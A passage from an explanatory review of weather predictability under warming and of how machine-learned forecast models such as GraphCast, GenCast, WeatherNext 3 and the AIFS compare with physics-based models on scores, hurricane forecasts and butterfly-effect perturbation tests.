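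Across the models, a 10% change in the strength of El Niño was associated with a 14% change in global forecast skill at 12 months. Stronger events have a larger effect on weather around the world, which makes that effect easier to distinguish from random variation. In CESM1, the predictable signal at 12 months grew by 27%, while the spread of the forecasts grew by only 4.7%. The forecasts therefore correlated better with outcomes, even though their absolute uncertainty increased slightly.

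Nobody can yet say which model is right. El Niño has grown stronger since 1970, which would favour the models with rising predictability if the trend continues, but US CLIVAR cites several recent studies that suggest it will weaken. Even if El Niño strengthens, its predictability may not rise. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Central-Pacific El Niño-Southern Oscillation less predictable under greenhouse warming*, studied events whose warming peaks in the central Pacific. El Niño forecasts lose much of their skill when they run through the northern spring, and for central Pacific events this loss was 25% larger on average in the warmer climate, with a significant increase in 26 of 34 models. As the ocean warms, unusually warm patches lose heat to the air faster and fade sooner. The spring loss of skill did not change for events that peak in the eastern Pacific.

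*Climate-driven changes in the predictability of seasonal precipitation* projects that seasonal rain will become more predictable in most of the tropics by 2100, except in northern South America and eastern India.

All of these seasonal results could be right even if the two-week limit has not changed. They depend on how strongly the ocean influences average weather, and that influence does little to improve a forecast for a particular day.

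### Hurricanes that strengthen just before landfall

Warming could also make the most dangerous forecasts harder without changing the average limit of predictability. Emanuel (2017), in *Will Global Warming Make Hurricane Forecasting More Difficult?*, argues that this will happen with hurricanes that strengthen rapidly just before they reach land. In October 2015, Hurricane Patricia's winds rose by 105 knots (about 195 km/h) in 24 hours off the Pacific coast of Mexico, when the official forecast had predicted a rise of 30 knots. In 1957, forecasters expected Hurricane Audrey to reach the Gulf coast late in the day with winds of 85 knots, but it arrived that morning with winds of about 130 knots and killed at least 416 people.

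The argument begins with a formula for how fast a hurricane can strengthen in ideal conditions:

dV/dt = (C ÷ 2h) × (P² − V²)

V is the storm's maximum wind and P its potential intensity, the highest wind that the temperatures of the sea and air allow. C measures how readily heat and moisture pass from sea to air, and h is the depth of the turbulent layer near the surface. With V at 30 m/s, P at 60 m/s, C at 0.001 and h at 2 km, the storm strengthens by about 110 knots a day. Warming is expected to raise P. Because P is squared in the equation, a 10% increase would make this storm strengthen 28% faster.

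Wind shear and cold water stirred up from below usually slow the strengthening of storms, so Emanuel also simulated whole populations of hurricanes. A simple hurricane model generated 6,000 storms that made landfall in the United States for each of six climate models and two periods, 1976–2005 and 2071–2100, the second under high emissions. In these simulations, wind speed rose by 60 knots in the 24 hours before landfall about once a century in the late twentieth-century climate and every 5 to 10 years by the end of this century. A rise of 100 knots went from practically never to as often as once a century. The historical record of 284 landfalls is consistent with the simulated storms for the present climate, but it is too short to test such rare events closely.

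Rapid strengthening before landfall became more common in the simulations partly because there were more storms. US landfalls rose by 118%, a large increase compared with other projections for the Atlantic. When Emanuel held the total number of Atlantic storms at today's level, such strengthening still became substantially more common.

Emanuel did not measure how fast forecast errors grow. The conclusion that forecasting will become harder assumes that rapid strengthening remains difficult to predict. Intensity forecasts improved little between 1990 and 2017. If they improve, more frequent rapid strengthening need not bring more surprises. Otherwise, forecasts could keep improving on average while the number of badly missed landfalls rises.

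### Why better forecasts do not show a more predictable atmosphere

The long rise in forecast skill does not show that the atmosphere has become easier to predict, because forecasting systems improved over the same period and any effect of warming is probably tiny by comparison. At the rate Stanford reported for wind and temperature, the roughly 1 °C of warming since 1980 would have shortened the predictability limit by about five hours, while forecasts gained about four days of lead time.

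Rerunning one unchanged forecast system over past decades removes the effect of better models but not of better observations. Better observations probably explain why scores from the ERA-Interim system rose even though the system did not change. Starting every rerun from only the kinds of observations available throughout the period would reduce this effect.

Twin experiments started from past days would avoid more of the problem of changing measurement quality, because the rate at which two model runs separated would not depend on how well instruments had measured the real weather. Researchers could then compare the 1980s with the 2020s. A learned model would need little computing for the reruns, but it would have trained on many of the same days, so its scores on them would look too good.

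Natural variation would affect the results of even a well-designed rerun of past forecasts. Amaya's group cites evidence that El Niño forecasts were more skilful at the beginning and end of the twentieth century than from the 1930s to the 1950s. *Global seasonal forecasts of marine heatwaves* reports that, over 30 years, the skill of marine heatwave forecasts peaked during the extreme El Niños of 1997–98 and 2015–16. A trend can therefore depend on which events fall near the start and end of the record. These examples concern seasonal forecasts, but unusual years also shifted the scores of ECMWF's six-day forecasts. If the effect of warming so far amounts to a few hours, a rerun of the past forty years might not detect it.

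## Forecast scores: learned models against physics-based models

Learned models now beat physics-based models on most standard scores, including those for upper-air winds, temperature, rain and hurricane tracks. The gains equal between a few hours and about a day of extra lead time. Some of the early models' advantage came from blurring their forecasts, which improves common scores. The size of any advantage also depends on what researchers treat as the true weather.

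### Setting up a fair test

Developers test learned models on recent years left out of the training data. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) trained Google DeepMind's GraphCast on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017 and tested it on later years against HRES, the high-resolution single forecast that ECMWF ran with the physics-based IFS. A single test year is a small sample because unusual weather can shift the scores.

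GraphCast started from ERA5, while HRES started from ECMWF's operational analysis, which could have given GraphCast an unfair advantage. ERA5's states for midnight and noon UTC use observations from up to nine hours later, while the operational analysis includes observations only up to three hours later. Lam and colleagues therefore started GraphCast at 06 and 18 UTC, when both sources use observations from up to three hours ahead. Real-time forecasts cannot start from ERA5 because ECMWF completes it after a delay. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) designed *RealBench* for operational conditions because most existing benchmarks rely on reanalyses such as ERA5.

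Researchers must also choose which estimate of the atmosphere to treat as the truth when they score a forecast. HRES would show an error at hour zero if scored against ERA5, because it starts from a different estimate. Lam and colleagues scored GraphCast against ERA5, and HRES against the states from which later HRES runs started. Both models then begin with zero error, but they are scored against different estimates, and a smoother estimate is easier to match.

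The choice of what to score against matters most for short forecasts. Suppose a one-day forecast of the 500 hPa height misses its own analysis by 5 m and a six-day forecast misses by 53 m. If a second analysis differs from the first by 5 m, in ways unrelated to the forecast errors, scoring against it raises the errors to 7.1 m (41% higher) and 53.2 m (less than 1% higher). *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) reports that the ensemble version of ECMWF's learned model could look less skilful than the IFS ensemble in the first days of the forecast when both were scored against IFS analyses. The deficit disappeared when both were scored against observations from weather balloons and ground stations.

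Stations are a more independent check, but they leave large gaps. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) used about 5,000 airport stations and, in 2024, about 15,000 others, most of them in Europe and North America. A station also measures one point, so a model with a finer grid has an advantage, especially in mountains. To reduce this advantage, researchers usually correct coarse temperature forecasts for the difference in height between the grid and the station. Scores also vary by location. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) mapped errors in five-day temperature forecasts for 2025, which were largest over high-latitude continents and larger in North America than in Europe.

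Shared benchmarks limit developers' freedom to choose test conditions that favor their own models. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), by researchers at Google and ECMWF, provides open evaluation code, common training and verification data, and baseline forecasts. Google Research's live score site, also called *WeatherBench 2*, covers forecasts 1 to 15 days ahead. The benchmark now runs on *WeatherBench-X*, the successor to the original code, which can also score forecasts against station and satellite observations. Google helps run the benchmark and also competes in it, so it matters that others can check the scores using the open code and data.

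### Why squared error rewards blurred forecasts

A squared-error score counts a misplaced storm as two errors, one where the storm was forecast and one where it hit. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. For example, if a storm of strength 10 hits one grid cell and every other cell stays calm, a forecast that puts the storm in the neighbouring cell is off by 10 in both cells, for a total squared error of 200. A forecast with no storm has a total of 100, and a forecast of strength 5 in each of the two cells has a total of 50.

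Blurring is also the best strategy for a forecaster who knows that the storm will hit one of the two cells but not which one. Picking a cell gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 200 the other half, an average of 100, while forecasting 5 in both cells always gives 50. In general, the average of all the possible outcomes has the lowest expected squared error. A network trained on squared error therefore learns to forecast something close to that average, which becomes smoother as the lead time grows and more outcomes become possible. This improves the score, but in the two-cell example it makes the forecast storm half as strong as the real one.

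Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on its errors over forecasts of up to three days, which improved its longer forecasts but also made them blurrier. The equations in HRES do not cause this blurring. To test whether blurring explained GraphCast's lead over HRES, they fitted the best possible blurring filter to each model. GraphCast beat HRES on 90% of their comparisons without the filters and on 88% with them, so blurring was not the main reason for its overall lead.

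Two ECMWF scientists have since proposed a way to see the effect of blurring directly. Bonavita and Geer (2025), in *Forecast verification using Information and Noise*, build on earlier work by Feng and colleagues and split a forecast's error into two parts. Information error measures how far the forecast gets the strength of the observed pattern of highs and lows wrong. Noise error measures the highs and lows in the forecast that do not belong to that pattern. With f, a and c for the forecast, the analysis and the seasonal norm, as before, and A for the activity of the observed weather, the calculation is

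FI = average of (f − c)(a − c) ÷ average of (a − c)²

information error = |1 − FI| × A

RMSE² = information error² + noise error²

Forecast information (FI) is 1 when the forecast contains the observed pattern at full strength and 0 when it contains none of it. The table shows the split for the five-point forecast used earlier to explain RMSE and ACC, and for two altered versions of it.

| | Original forecast | Anomalies shrunk by a fifth | Anomalies enlarged by a quarter |
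|---|---|---|---|
| ACC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| RMSE | 44.7 m | 42.4 m | 53.0 m |
| Forecast information | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Information error | 14.1 m | 25.5 m | 0 m |
| Noise error | 42.4 m | 33.9 m | 53.0 m |

Shrinking the anomalies lowers the RMSE only by reducing the noise error, while the information error almost doubles.

Bonavita and Geer propose information error as a measure of how well a forecast can tell different outcomes apart. They say post-processing cannot improve this quality, but the last column shows that enlarging the anomalies reduces information error to zero without adding any knowledge of the weather. Information error partly measures whether the forecast's highs and lows are strong enough, so it means little without the noise error.

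They applied the split to GraphCast's forecasts from March 2024 to February 2025. Measured by information error, GraphCast still led the IFS by about 12 hours for the 500 hPa height. For temperature near the ground, surface wind and sea-level pressure, the IFS had an equal or lower information error. Much of GraphCast's lead in RMSE near the surface therefore came from weaker forecast activity. Because damping itself raises the information error, this is better evidence that GraphCast's surface forecasts were too smooth than that they contained less information.

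Averaging a physics-based ensemble has a similar effect. Ten days ahead, the mean of ECMWF's ensemble had an ACC above 0.7 in the northern hemisphere, compared with about 0.6 for the control run. Its information error was no better than a typical member's, and between days 5 and 10 it was worse than the control run's by the equivalent of 18 to 24 hours. In *Separating the signal from the noise* (2026), a summary of the journal version, Bonavita and Geer conclude that a forecast can get better scores while losing predictive skill. Someone who only needs the best single estimate of tomorrow's temperature may still prefer the smoother forecast.

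### Scoring a whole ensemble

An ensemble can express uncertainty without blurring, because each member can contain a sharp storm and the members can differ on where it goes. The usual score for an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = mean distance from the members to the observation − ½ × mean distance between members

If an ensemble's two members forecast 30 and 34 °C and the day reaches 36 °C, they miss by 6 and 2 degrees, an average of 4. The CRPS subtracts half the average distance between members from that average miss. The four ways to pair the members, counting each with itself, give distances of 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2, so the ensemble scores 4 − 1 = 3. A single forecast of 32 °C, the mean of the two, scores 4, the size of its miss, because one member has no spread to subtract. Lower is better, so the ensemble scores better than its mean because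 its spread showed that 32 °C was uncertain.

The CRPS also does not reward blurring in the storm example. Two members that each put a storm of strength 10 in a different cell score 2.5 in each cell, or 5 in total, while two members that both forecast 5 in both cells score 10, which is worse. Developers of newer learned models therefore train on the CRPS. Lang and Magnusson explain that random noise inside the AIFS ensemble's network makes each member different, and that the developers run two members during training and score them together. GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind ensemble model, instead uses diffusion, which refines random noise into a forecast over many passes through the network.

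Scoring each place separately can miss unrealistic combinations of weather across places. In the storm example, an ensemble with storms in both cells in one member and none in the other would also score 5, although neither member shows the single storm that the forecaster expects. Google trained WeatherNext 3, its latest model, on this kind of point-by-point score. Rasp and colleagues report that this training still produces largely realistic weather maps, and they also check rain forecasts by scoring averages and maxima over larger areas.

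The spread-skill ratio tests how well an ensemble represents forecast uncertainty. It is the ensemble's spread divided by the RMSE of the ensemble mean, calculated over many forecasts. The ideal ratio is 1. A lower ratio means the spread is too small for the forecast errors, and a higher one means it is too large. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found a ratio of 0.65 to 0.7 for the IFS ensemble's short-range forecasts of near-surface temperature over land, rising to about 0.88 after five days.

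The AIFS ensemble had the opposite problem in the upper air, where its spread was too large. Lang and Magnusson suspect that its starting states are the cause, because they are disturbed in the same way as those of the IFS ensemble. The IFS ensemble has larger forecast errors, so these disturbances may be too strong for the AIFS ensemble. A ratio of 1 would show that the spread has the right size on average, but not that small errors grow in the network as they do in the atmosphere.

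### From GraphCast to WeatherNext 3

GraphCast's main result, now of historical interest, is from 2022. Lam and colleagues compared it with HRES on 69 combinations of variable and height at 20 lead times, and GraphCast had the lower RMSE in 90.3% of the 1,380 comparisons. HRES did better mostly in the stratosphere. Without the two highest levels, GraphCast was significantly better in 99.7% of comparisons. These percentages overstate the evidence because errors at neighbouring heights and lead times are closely related. For the 500 hPa height, GraphCast's RMSE was about 7 to 14% lower. The comparison was also between a network trained to predict an average and a single run of a physics-based model, which is not designed to predict one.

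Later work moved to ensembles. Running a single-forecast network from many slightly altered starting states produces an ensemble with little compute. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, did this with GraphCast and two other networks, altering the starting states in four ways and making 50 members with each. The ensembles still trailed both the IFS ensemble and the AIFS ensemble, and the choice of network mattered more than the method of altering the starting states. The learned models started from ERA5 and the group scored every forecast against ERA5, which should have favoured the networks over the IFS.

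Networks trained as ensembles do better. According to Google, GenCast beat the IFS ensemble on over 96% of targets, and WeatherNext 2 improved on GenCast by 10 to 20%. Wessel and colleagues, at Leipzig and Exeter, independently compared the models' forecasts of temperature near the ground over land in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's CRPS was 25% lower than the IFS ensemble's, and GenCast's was 17% lower. A statistical correction of the kind weather services routinely apply lowered the CRPS of the IFS forecasts by 14%. More than half of WeatherNext 2's lead over the raw IFS for this variable could therefore come from correcting known biases and poor spread.

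WeatherNext 3 appeared in September 2026. It produces a 15-day, 64-member ensemble every hour, with a grid spacing of about 10 km for surface weather. Rasp and colleagues tested a version trained up to the end of 2023 on forecasts for 2024. Its CRPS for upper-air variables was about 5% lower than WeatherNext 2's, which they equate to six more hours of lead time. This gain came much faster than the historical rate of progress, but it is small compared with the remaining gap to the theoretical limit.

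Rain scores can depend heavily on the data used to check the forecasts. At short lead times, WeatherNext 3's CRPS for rain was up to 60% lower than those of WeatherNext 2 and the IFS ensemble when measured against a global satellite estimate, up to 30% lower against US weather radar, and up to 10% lower against rain gauges. The satellite estimate was part of WeatherNext 3's training data, so the smaller figures are a safer guide to its skill. Rasp and colleagues did not score six-hour totals above 4 mm because heavier rain was too rare for reliable scores.

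WeatherNext 3's developers also ran a live test against version 2 of the AIFS ensemble from 1 July to 11 August 2026. WeatherNext 3's upper-air scores were about 10% better on average in the first week. It also had lower errors in temperature and humidity at stations it had not trained on, and about 5% lower errors in surface wind. The test was short, covering six weeks of one summer, and the developers ran it themselves. They scored each model's upper-air forecasts against its own analysis, and found that interpolation and the choice of reference data explained part of the gap at the surface. Google also cites live evaluations by the company Brightband, in which WeatherNext 3 ranks as the most accurate global model so far.

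### ECMWF's own scores

ECMWF's comparisons are useful because it runs both kinds of model. For 2025, Haiden and Chevallier report that the AIFS's rain forecasts were about 10% better than the IFS's in the medium range, equivalent to a gain of half a day to a day of lead time. The same percentage improvement gives a larger gain in lead time for rain than for upper-air winds because rain errors grow more slowly with lead time. For temperature near the ground, the AIFS made fewer large errors, especially in still, cold winter weather, which is difficult to forecast with physics-based models.

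The comparison is less clear for surface wind. Lang and Magnusson scored the two ensembles from March 2024 to March 2025 and found that the IFS ensemble forecast wind better at ground stations. ECMWF's technical advisory committee, quoted by Haiden and Chevallier, noted in October 2025 that the AIFS leads on surface wind, especially over Europe and flat terrain. The two findings may differ because they cover different regions or different versions of the AIFS. For rain, the learned ensemble scored better at stations only in the first half of the 15-day forecast.

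Some errors also don't show up in average scores. Lang and Magnusson list false traces of rain in deserts, blocky cloud patterns and spells of unrealistic cold in places such as the Red Sea after the first week. In April 2025, Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in a day to the southern Alps. The AIFS and IFS ensembles both gave early warning of an extreme event but forecast too little rain. The AIFS was further off, probably in part because its grid is coarser, with a spacing of about 30 km compared with 9 km for the IFS. Two weeks later the AIFS did better in a French heatwave, when the IFS forecasts were too cold even a day ahead.

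The physics-based ensemble is improving too, and its scores need to be interpreted with the same care. ECMWF's slides on the May 2026 upgrade show a slightly worse CRPS for rain overall, because the new version forecasts light rain more often. But its forecasts of more than 10 mm in a day improved, so someone preparing for floods would prefer it to the old version.

### Hurricanes

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) checks its official hurricane forecasts, and the models its forecasters use, against a best estimate of each storm's path and strength that it makes afterwards. It measures skill as the percentage by which a forecast's error is lower than that of a simple baseline. For tracks, the baseline uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no information about the surrounding atmosphere.

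The 2025 hurricane season was the first when the US National Hurricane Center used AI models in real-time operations. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecast Verification Report* that Google DeepMind's ensemble mean slightly beat the official Atlantic track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it excelled from two to five days ahead. The official forecasts beat nearly everything else, with average Atlantic errors of 20 nautical miles (37 km) at 12 hours and 162 nautical miles (300 km) at five days. The leading US physics-based global model was among the least skilful for track. Forecasters could consult DeepMind's model, so the official forecasts were not fully independent of it. The Atlantic comparison also leaves out the first two storms of the season.

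Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, was hard to forecast, with weak steering winds and wide disagreement among models. According to NOAA, NHC's parent agency, DeepMind's track forecasts were comparable to or slightly better than the official ones, and much better than those of the other individual models.

Intensity was harder for some learned models. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that ECMWF's learned model forecast hurricane tracks better than the IFS did in 2025 but had essentially no skill on intensity. Haiden and Chevallier also found that the AIFS makes storms too weak. Training on analyses would produce this error, because a grid of about 30 km cannot show the narrow ring of strongest winds around a hurricane's eye, and blurring weakens those winds further. DeepMind's model trains on records of observed storms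 as well as on analyses. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August that its three-day cyclone forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. This one-day gain is measured against earlier models, so it is consistent with the model's slight lead over NHC's forecasters.

Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports 2026 results up to 6 September, compiled by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors of any publicly available model across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, and its five-day errors were up to 30% lower than the official forecast's. Its intensity forecasts matched NHC's, but both were less accurate than HCCA, a method that combines several models and corrects their known biases. These results do not cover the late season, which produced about 70% of Atlantic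 hurricane activity in 2025.

In August 2026, ECMWF added a correction to its learned model that cut intensity errors to a third in tests on 2025 storms. So far the correction applies only to the single forecast, and the ensemble still tends to make hurricanes too weak.

Consistency from one forecast to the next also matters to people who order evacuations. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much lower track errors than any other model or the official forecast, but its predicted path jumped from run to run. NHC moved its track east in small steps, and Franklin judged that it settled on the right path sooner. Lowell may be an exception, since ECMWF's advisory committee had found learned forecasts less jumpy than physics-based ones, but human forecasters still smooth out changes better than models do.

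### What weather services run, and where the forecasts start

ECMWF now runs learned and physics-based forecasts side by side. The 51-member AIFS ensemble went into operation on 1 July 2025, and version 2 followed on 12 May 2026, the same day as the IFS upgrade. As of June, ECMWF had tentatively scheduled a third version for the last quarter of the year. It expects the physical and learned systems to keep developing together. CNN (2025) reported that NOAA and its partners were also preparing their own AI models for testing in the 2026 Atlantic season.

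Most learned models still start from a physics-based analysis, so their scores can change when the physics-based model does. Chantry and colleagues compared the new AIFS with the old one after the May upgrade of the IFS, and the new version appeared worse, especially in the Arctic. When they started and scored both versions with the new analysis, they found that training on data from the upgraded IFS had helped. Rasp and colleagues trained the operational WeatherNext 3 on data up to 30 June 2026 to include as much of the new analysis as possible.

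Starting a forecast from an analysis also means starting from older data. Global centres produce an analysis every six hours and need several more hours to finish and publish it. According to Rasp and colleagues, the latest available analysis is therefore always 6 to 12 hours old. WeatherNext 3 adds hourly images from geostationary satellites, which are at least five hours more recent than the analysis. For rain, hourly forecasts with these images gain two to three hours of lead time over a version of the model that starts every six hours. Most of that gain comes from starting more often. The model still needs two analyses as input, so it only partly replaces the physics-based system.

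A more radical approach trains a network to predict future observations directly from past ones, without an analysis. ECMWF has shown that its version, AI-DOP (direct observation prediction), can produce medium-range forecasts. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026), in *AI-DOP*, describe the approach as a rapidly evolving line of research. Other groups use networks to turn observations into an analysis, from which a learned model can start its forecast. To extend practical predictability, either approach would need to estimate the present weather more accurately than existing analyses do, or deliver the forecast sooner. Rasp and colleagues call the results promising, but most of these global systems are not yet operational or have coarser grids than physics-based models.

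## Perturbation tests: do learned models reproduce the growth of tiny errors?

Researchers use twin experiments, which compare forecasts started from nearly identical conditions, to test whether small errors grow in a learned model as they do in the atmosphere, because forecast scores don't measure this. So far, no learned weather model has reproduced in a physically consistent way the butterfly effect, in which smaller errors grow faster and limit how far ahead any forecast can reach. This probably matters little for an average forecast today, but it makes learned models unreliable for estimating the limit of predictability.

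### The first test

In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig tested Pangu-Weather, Huawei's learned model, against ICON, the physics-based model of the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. Both models started from ECMWF's analysis for 26 June 2021, when there were strong thunderstorms over North America. Selz and Craig added samples from ECMWF's estimate of the uncertainty in that analysis to the starting state, first at full size and then at a thousandth of that size.

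With full-size errors, the forecasts in each ensemble drifted apart at similar rates in the two models after the first day. When the errors were tiny, the differences between forecasts grew explosively within hours in ICON. In Pangu-Weather, the energy of these differences only tripled in three days, hardly faster than with full-size errors, and ended up about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON. If the atmosphere behaved like Pangu-Weather, more accurate starting states could extend forecasts without limit.

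A learned model with realistic error growth would be valuable because it could run such experiments with far less computing. ICON's run on a 2.5 km grid took 1.3 million core hours, and each Pangu-Weather experiment took 16 core hours.

### Six models and six criteria

Pangu-Weather was an early learned model, so newer designs might have done better. In 2026 Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, added five more models to the comparison:

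- GraphCast and GenCast, the Google DeepMind models.
- Aurora, a Microsoft model with about five times as many adjustable weights as Pangu-Weather, which trained on forecasts and climate simulations as well as analyses.
- FourCastNet, an Nvidia model that represents the weather as waves on a sphere.
- NeuralGCM, a Google hybrid that solves the equations of motion for the large-scale flow and uses a network only for processes such as thunderstorms and clouds.

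Selz and Craig ran each model as a five-member ensemble for three days from the same date, with starting errors a thousandth the size of those in current forecasts. GenCast normally gives each member different random noise, so they gave all its members the same noise to isolate the effect of the starting state. They ran ICON on grids of 2.5, 20, 40 and 80 km. Only the 2.5 km grid simulated thunderstorms directly, and it served as the main reference.

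The measure of spread was the difference kinetic energy, which adds the variances of the eastward wind u and the northward wind v across the ensemble, here about 9 km up:

DKE = var(u) + var(v)

In ICON on the 2.5 km grid, this energy grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours, doubling every 43 minutes on average. After about two days it was doubling roughly once a day. The learned models also reached that slower rate, but they fell into two groups in their early behaviour.

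The six criteria come from the three-stage account of how errors grow from thunderstorms to large weather systems. One is the share of error growth due to divergent wind, which spreads outwards, as from the top of a thunderstorm, rather than circling around highs and lows.

| Criterion | ICON | Learned models without fast early growth | Learned models with fast early growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the first 12 hours | Very fast on all four grids | Slow, or a slight decrease | Faster than later growth, with GraphCast closest to ICON |
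| Where differences first appear | Where rain is falling | Where ECMWF's operational ensemble spreads | Scattered widely, like noise |
| Correlation with the spread pattern of ECMWF's ensemble | About 0.2 | Above 0.5 | Varies widely |
| Size of the main differences after 12 hours | Shifts to the smallest scales the grid can represent | Shifts to larger scales | Some shift to small scales, caused by noise |
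| Share of growth from divergent wind | Over 50% | 30–40% | Varies, but below 50% |
| Limit as the starting error shrinks | 12–13 days | None | About 15–17 days for GraphCast and NeuralGCM, with weaker signs for the others |

GraphCast and GenCast had fast early error growth, but Pangu-Weather and Aurora did not. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM had it on graphics processors (GPUs), the usual hardware for neural networks, but not on ordinary processors (CPUs). GraphCast's differences were about five times smaller on a CPU than on a GPU. Selz and Craig could not run GenCast or Aurora on a CPU.

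Physical error growth should not depend on the chip that runs the model. GPUs often run networks at reduced numerical precision, and the resulting rounding errors can be larger than the tiny errors that the researchers added. Some GPU calculations also give slightly different results each time, even from identical inputs. At small scales, the energy of the differences stopped growing at a level at least ten times below true saturation, which also suggests numerical noise.

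### Testing for a limit

The last row of the table comes from a separate set of runs. Selz and Craig used ten sizes of starting error, from 100% to 0.1% of today's, and ran each ensemble for 45 days. They recorded the day on which the difference energy reached 25% of saturation, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75 between runs by the relation given earlier. This threshold is stricter than those in most twin experiments, which is one reason ICON's limit of 12 to 13 days is shorter than the usual two to three weeks.

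To turn these results into a single number, they compared how much lead time each cut in the starting error gained:

limit index = 1 − (gain between 1% and 0.1%) ÷ (gain between 100% and 10%)

The index is 0 if each cut in initial error extends the forecast by as much as the one before, so that there is no limit, and 1 if the last cuts add nothing. If today's errors are a tenth of saturation, the steady two-day doubling described earlier gives an index of 0, and Brisch and Kantz's formula gives about 0.95. Pangu-Weather, Aurora and the CPU versions of FourCastNet and NeuralGCM all had an index close to 0.

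Blurring alone cannot explain why the learned models failed to reproduce the butterfly effect. They tend to blur small features, so they might lack the scales where errors grow fastest. But ICON on an 80 km grid is about as smooth as most of the learned models and still reproduced the main features of the effect, while GenCast, which keeps realistic detail down to about 300 km, did not.

All of these runs started from a single date, and the main reference is itself a model. The single date is the smaller concern because Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same slow growth in their own network, using 16-member ensembles started from 24 dates in 2020 and 2021.

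### Models trained to produce ensembles

Most of the models in the 2026 comparison were trained to make a single forecast. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, looked at four that were trained as ensembles: GenCast, the AIFS ensemble, FourCastNet 3 and an ensemble version of NeuralGCM. Each produced 50 members from 26 June 2021. In all four, the largest differences between members moved to larger scales over five days, as they should. At wavelengths of 4,000 km and longer, the spread was close to that of the IFS ensemble after about 12 hours.

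At 400 km the test was less informative. Three of the models had as much spread as the IFS ensemble at the first output, and the IFS spread was already saturated at that scale, so there was no early growth to measure. The NeuralGCM ensemble started with less than a tenth of that spread and should have caught up quickly, but it did not. Selz and Craig point out that an ensemble generated with a model's usual random noise measures how uncertainty of today's size grows, so it cannot show what happens to a tiny error.

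Chen and colleagues found another problem in how the models distribute the wind's energy. Over five days, the IFS ensemble lost energy at small scales, while GenCast and the AIFS ensemble gained it. They suspect the cause is the random noise in these two models, which is independent from one point to the next, unlike real weather. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, a post about a separate study of GenCast, also describes a "systematic, noise-like bias at the mesoscale", the range of sizes between single thunderstorms and whole cyclones. A model can therefore produce a realistic amount of small-scale detail and still behave unrealistically.

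### Predicting the past

Hassanzadeh's group instead trained networks to predict the weather backwards. The training is the same as for a forecast, except that the network learns to turn each state into the one before it. The group calls the result a backcast.

Backcasts should be nearly impossible because friction and mixing erase information. Heat spreading along a metal bar is a simple example. A wavy temperature pattern fades as

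size after time t = starting size × e^(−κk²t)

where k is the wavenumber and κ measures how fast heat spreads. Suppose one pattern fades to a tenth of its size in an hour. A pattern with half the wavelength fades four times as fast, to a ten-thousandth. Going backwards reverses the sign in the exponent, so an hour multiplies an error in the first pattern by 10 and an error in the second by 10,000. In a system with many small scales, these errors soon overwhelm everything else. Chaos adds to the problem: in Lorenz's 1963 system, errors grow about 16 times faster backwards than forwards.

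The networks did far better than this reasoning suggests. Trained on ERA5, the forecast network kept an ACC above 0.6 for the 500 hPa height for 9.1 days and the backcast network for 6.5 days, so forecasts reached 40% further. When the group repeated the experiment with PlaSim, a simplified global climate model with a grid of about 300 km, forecasts reached 60 to 90% further than backcasts.

PlaSim's own equations make tiny errors grow rapidly, as ICON's do. The networks trained on PlaSim's output did not reproduce this growth in forecasts or backcasts. The small scales that make backcasts fail are also the ones where errors grow fastest, so the group suspected that coarse-graining explained both results. Coarse-graining removes small scales, fast changes or some variables from the training data.

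### Putting the small scales back

To test this idea, the group needed a system simple enough to record in full. They chose one that Lorenz devised in 1996. It has eight slow variables X, arranged in a circle, which stand for large-scale weather. Each is linked to 32 fast variables Y, which stand for small-scale processes, giving 256 in all. With the group's settings, the equations are

dX(i)/dt = X(i−1) × [X(i+1) − X(i−2)] − X(i) + 20 − sum over j of Y(i, j)

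dY(i, j)/dt = −100 × Y(i, j+1) × [Y(i, j+2) − Y(i, j−1)] − 10 × Y(i, j) + X(i)

The products pass energy between neighbours, the terms −X and −10Y act as friction, and the constant 20 drives the system. One unit of time corresponds to about five days of weather.

The group trained 12 networks with the same structure and the same squared-error score. The networks covered every combination of direction (forwards or backwards), input (only the slow variables or all 264) and time step (equivalent to about 36 minutes, 3 hours or 6 hours). The group also used the 36-minute step to solve the equations.

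The table converts the group's growth rates for tiny errors in the slow variables into doubling times.

| System | Growth rate per time unit | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz's equations | 21.9 | 3.8 hours |
| Network with all variables, 36-minute step | 26.8 | 3.1 hours |
| Network with slow variables only, 36-minute step | 3.05 | 27 hours |
| Network with slow variables only, 6-hour step | 2.81 | 30 hours |

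The network with complete data made errors grow about as fast as the equations do. As with the equations, its backcasts blew up and smaller errors grew faster. Without the fast variables, errors grew about eight times more slowly, and shortening the step made little difference. All 12 networks were trained on squared error, so training on squared error alone does not remove the butterfly effect.

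The slow-only network with a 6-hour step also forecast the slow variables better. After 4.5 days its error was about a seventh of that of the network with all the variables. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to slower error growth, but training may explain part of the difference. Over a single 36-minute step, before errors had time to grow, the full network's error was already about seven times the slow-only network's. A perfectly trained network could not do worse with more information. The full network probably did worse because it had to predict 264 variables instead of eight. This weakens the claim about accuracy more than the claim about error growth, which rests on a close match with the equations.

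### Shorter steps in Pangu-Weather

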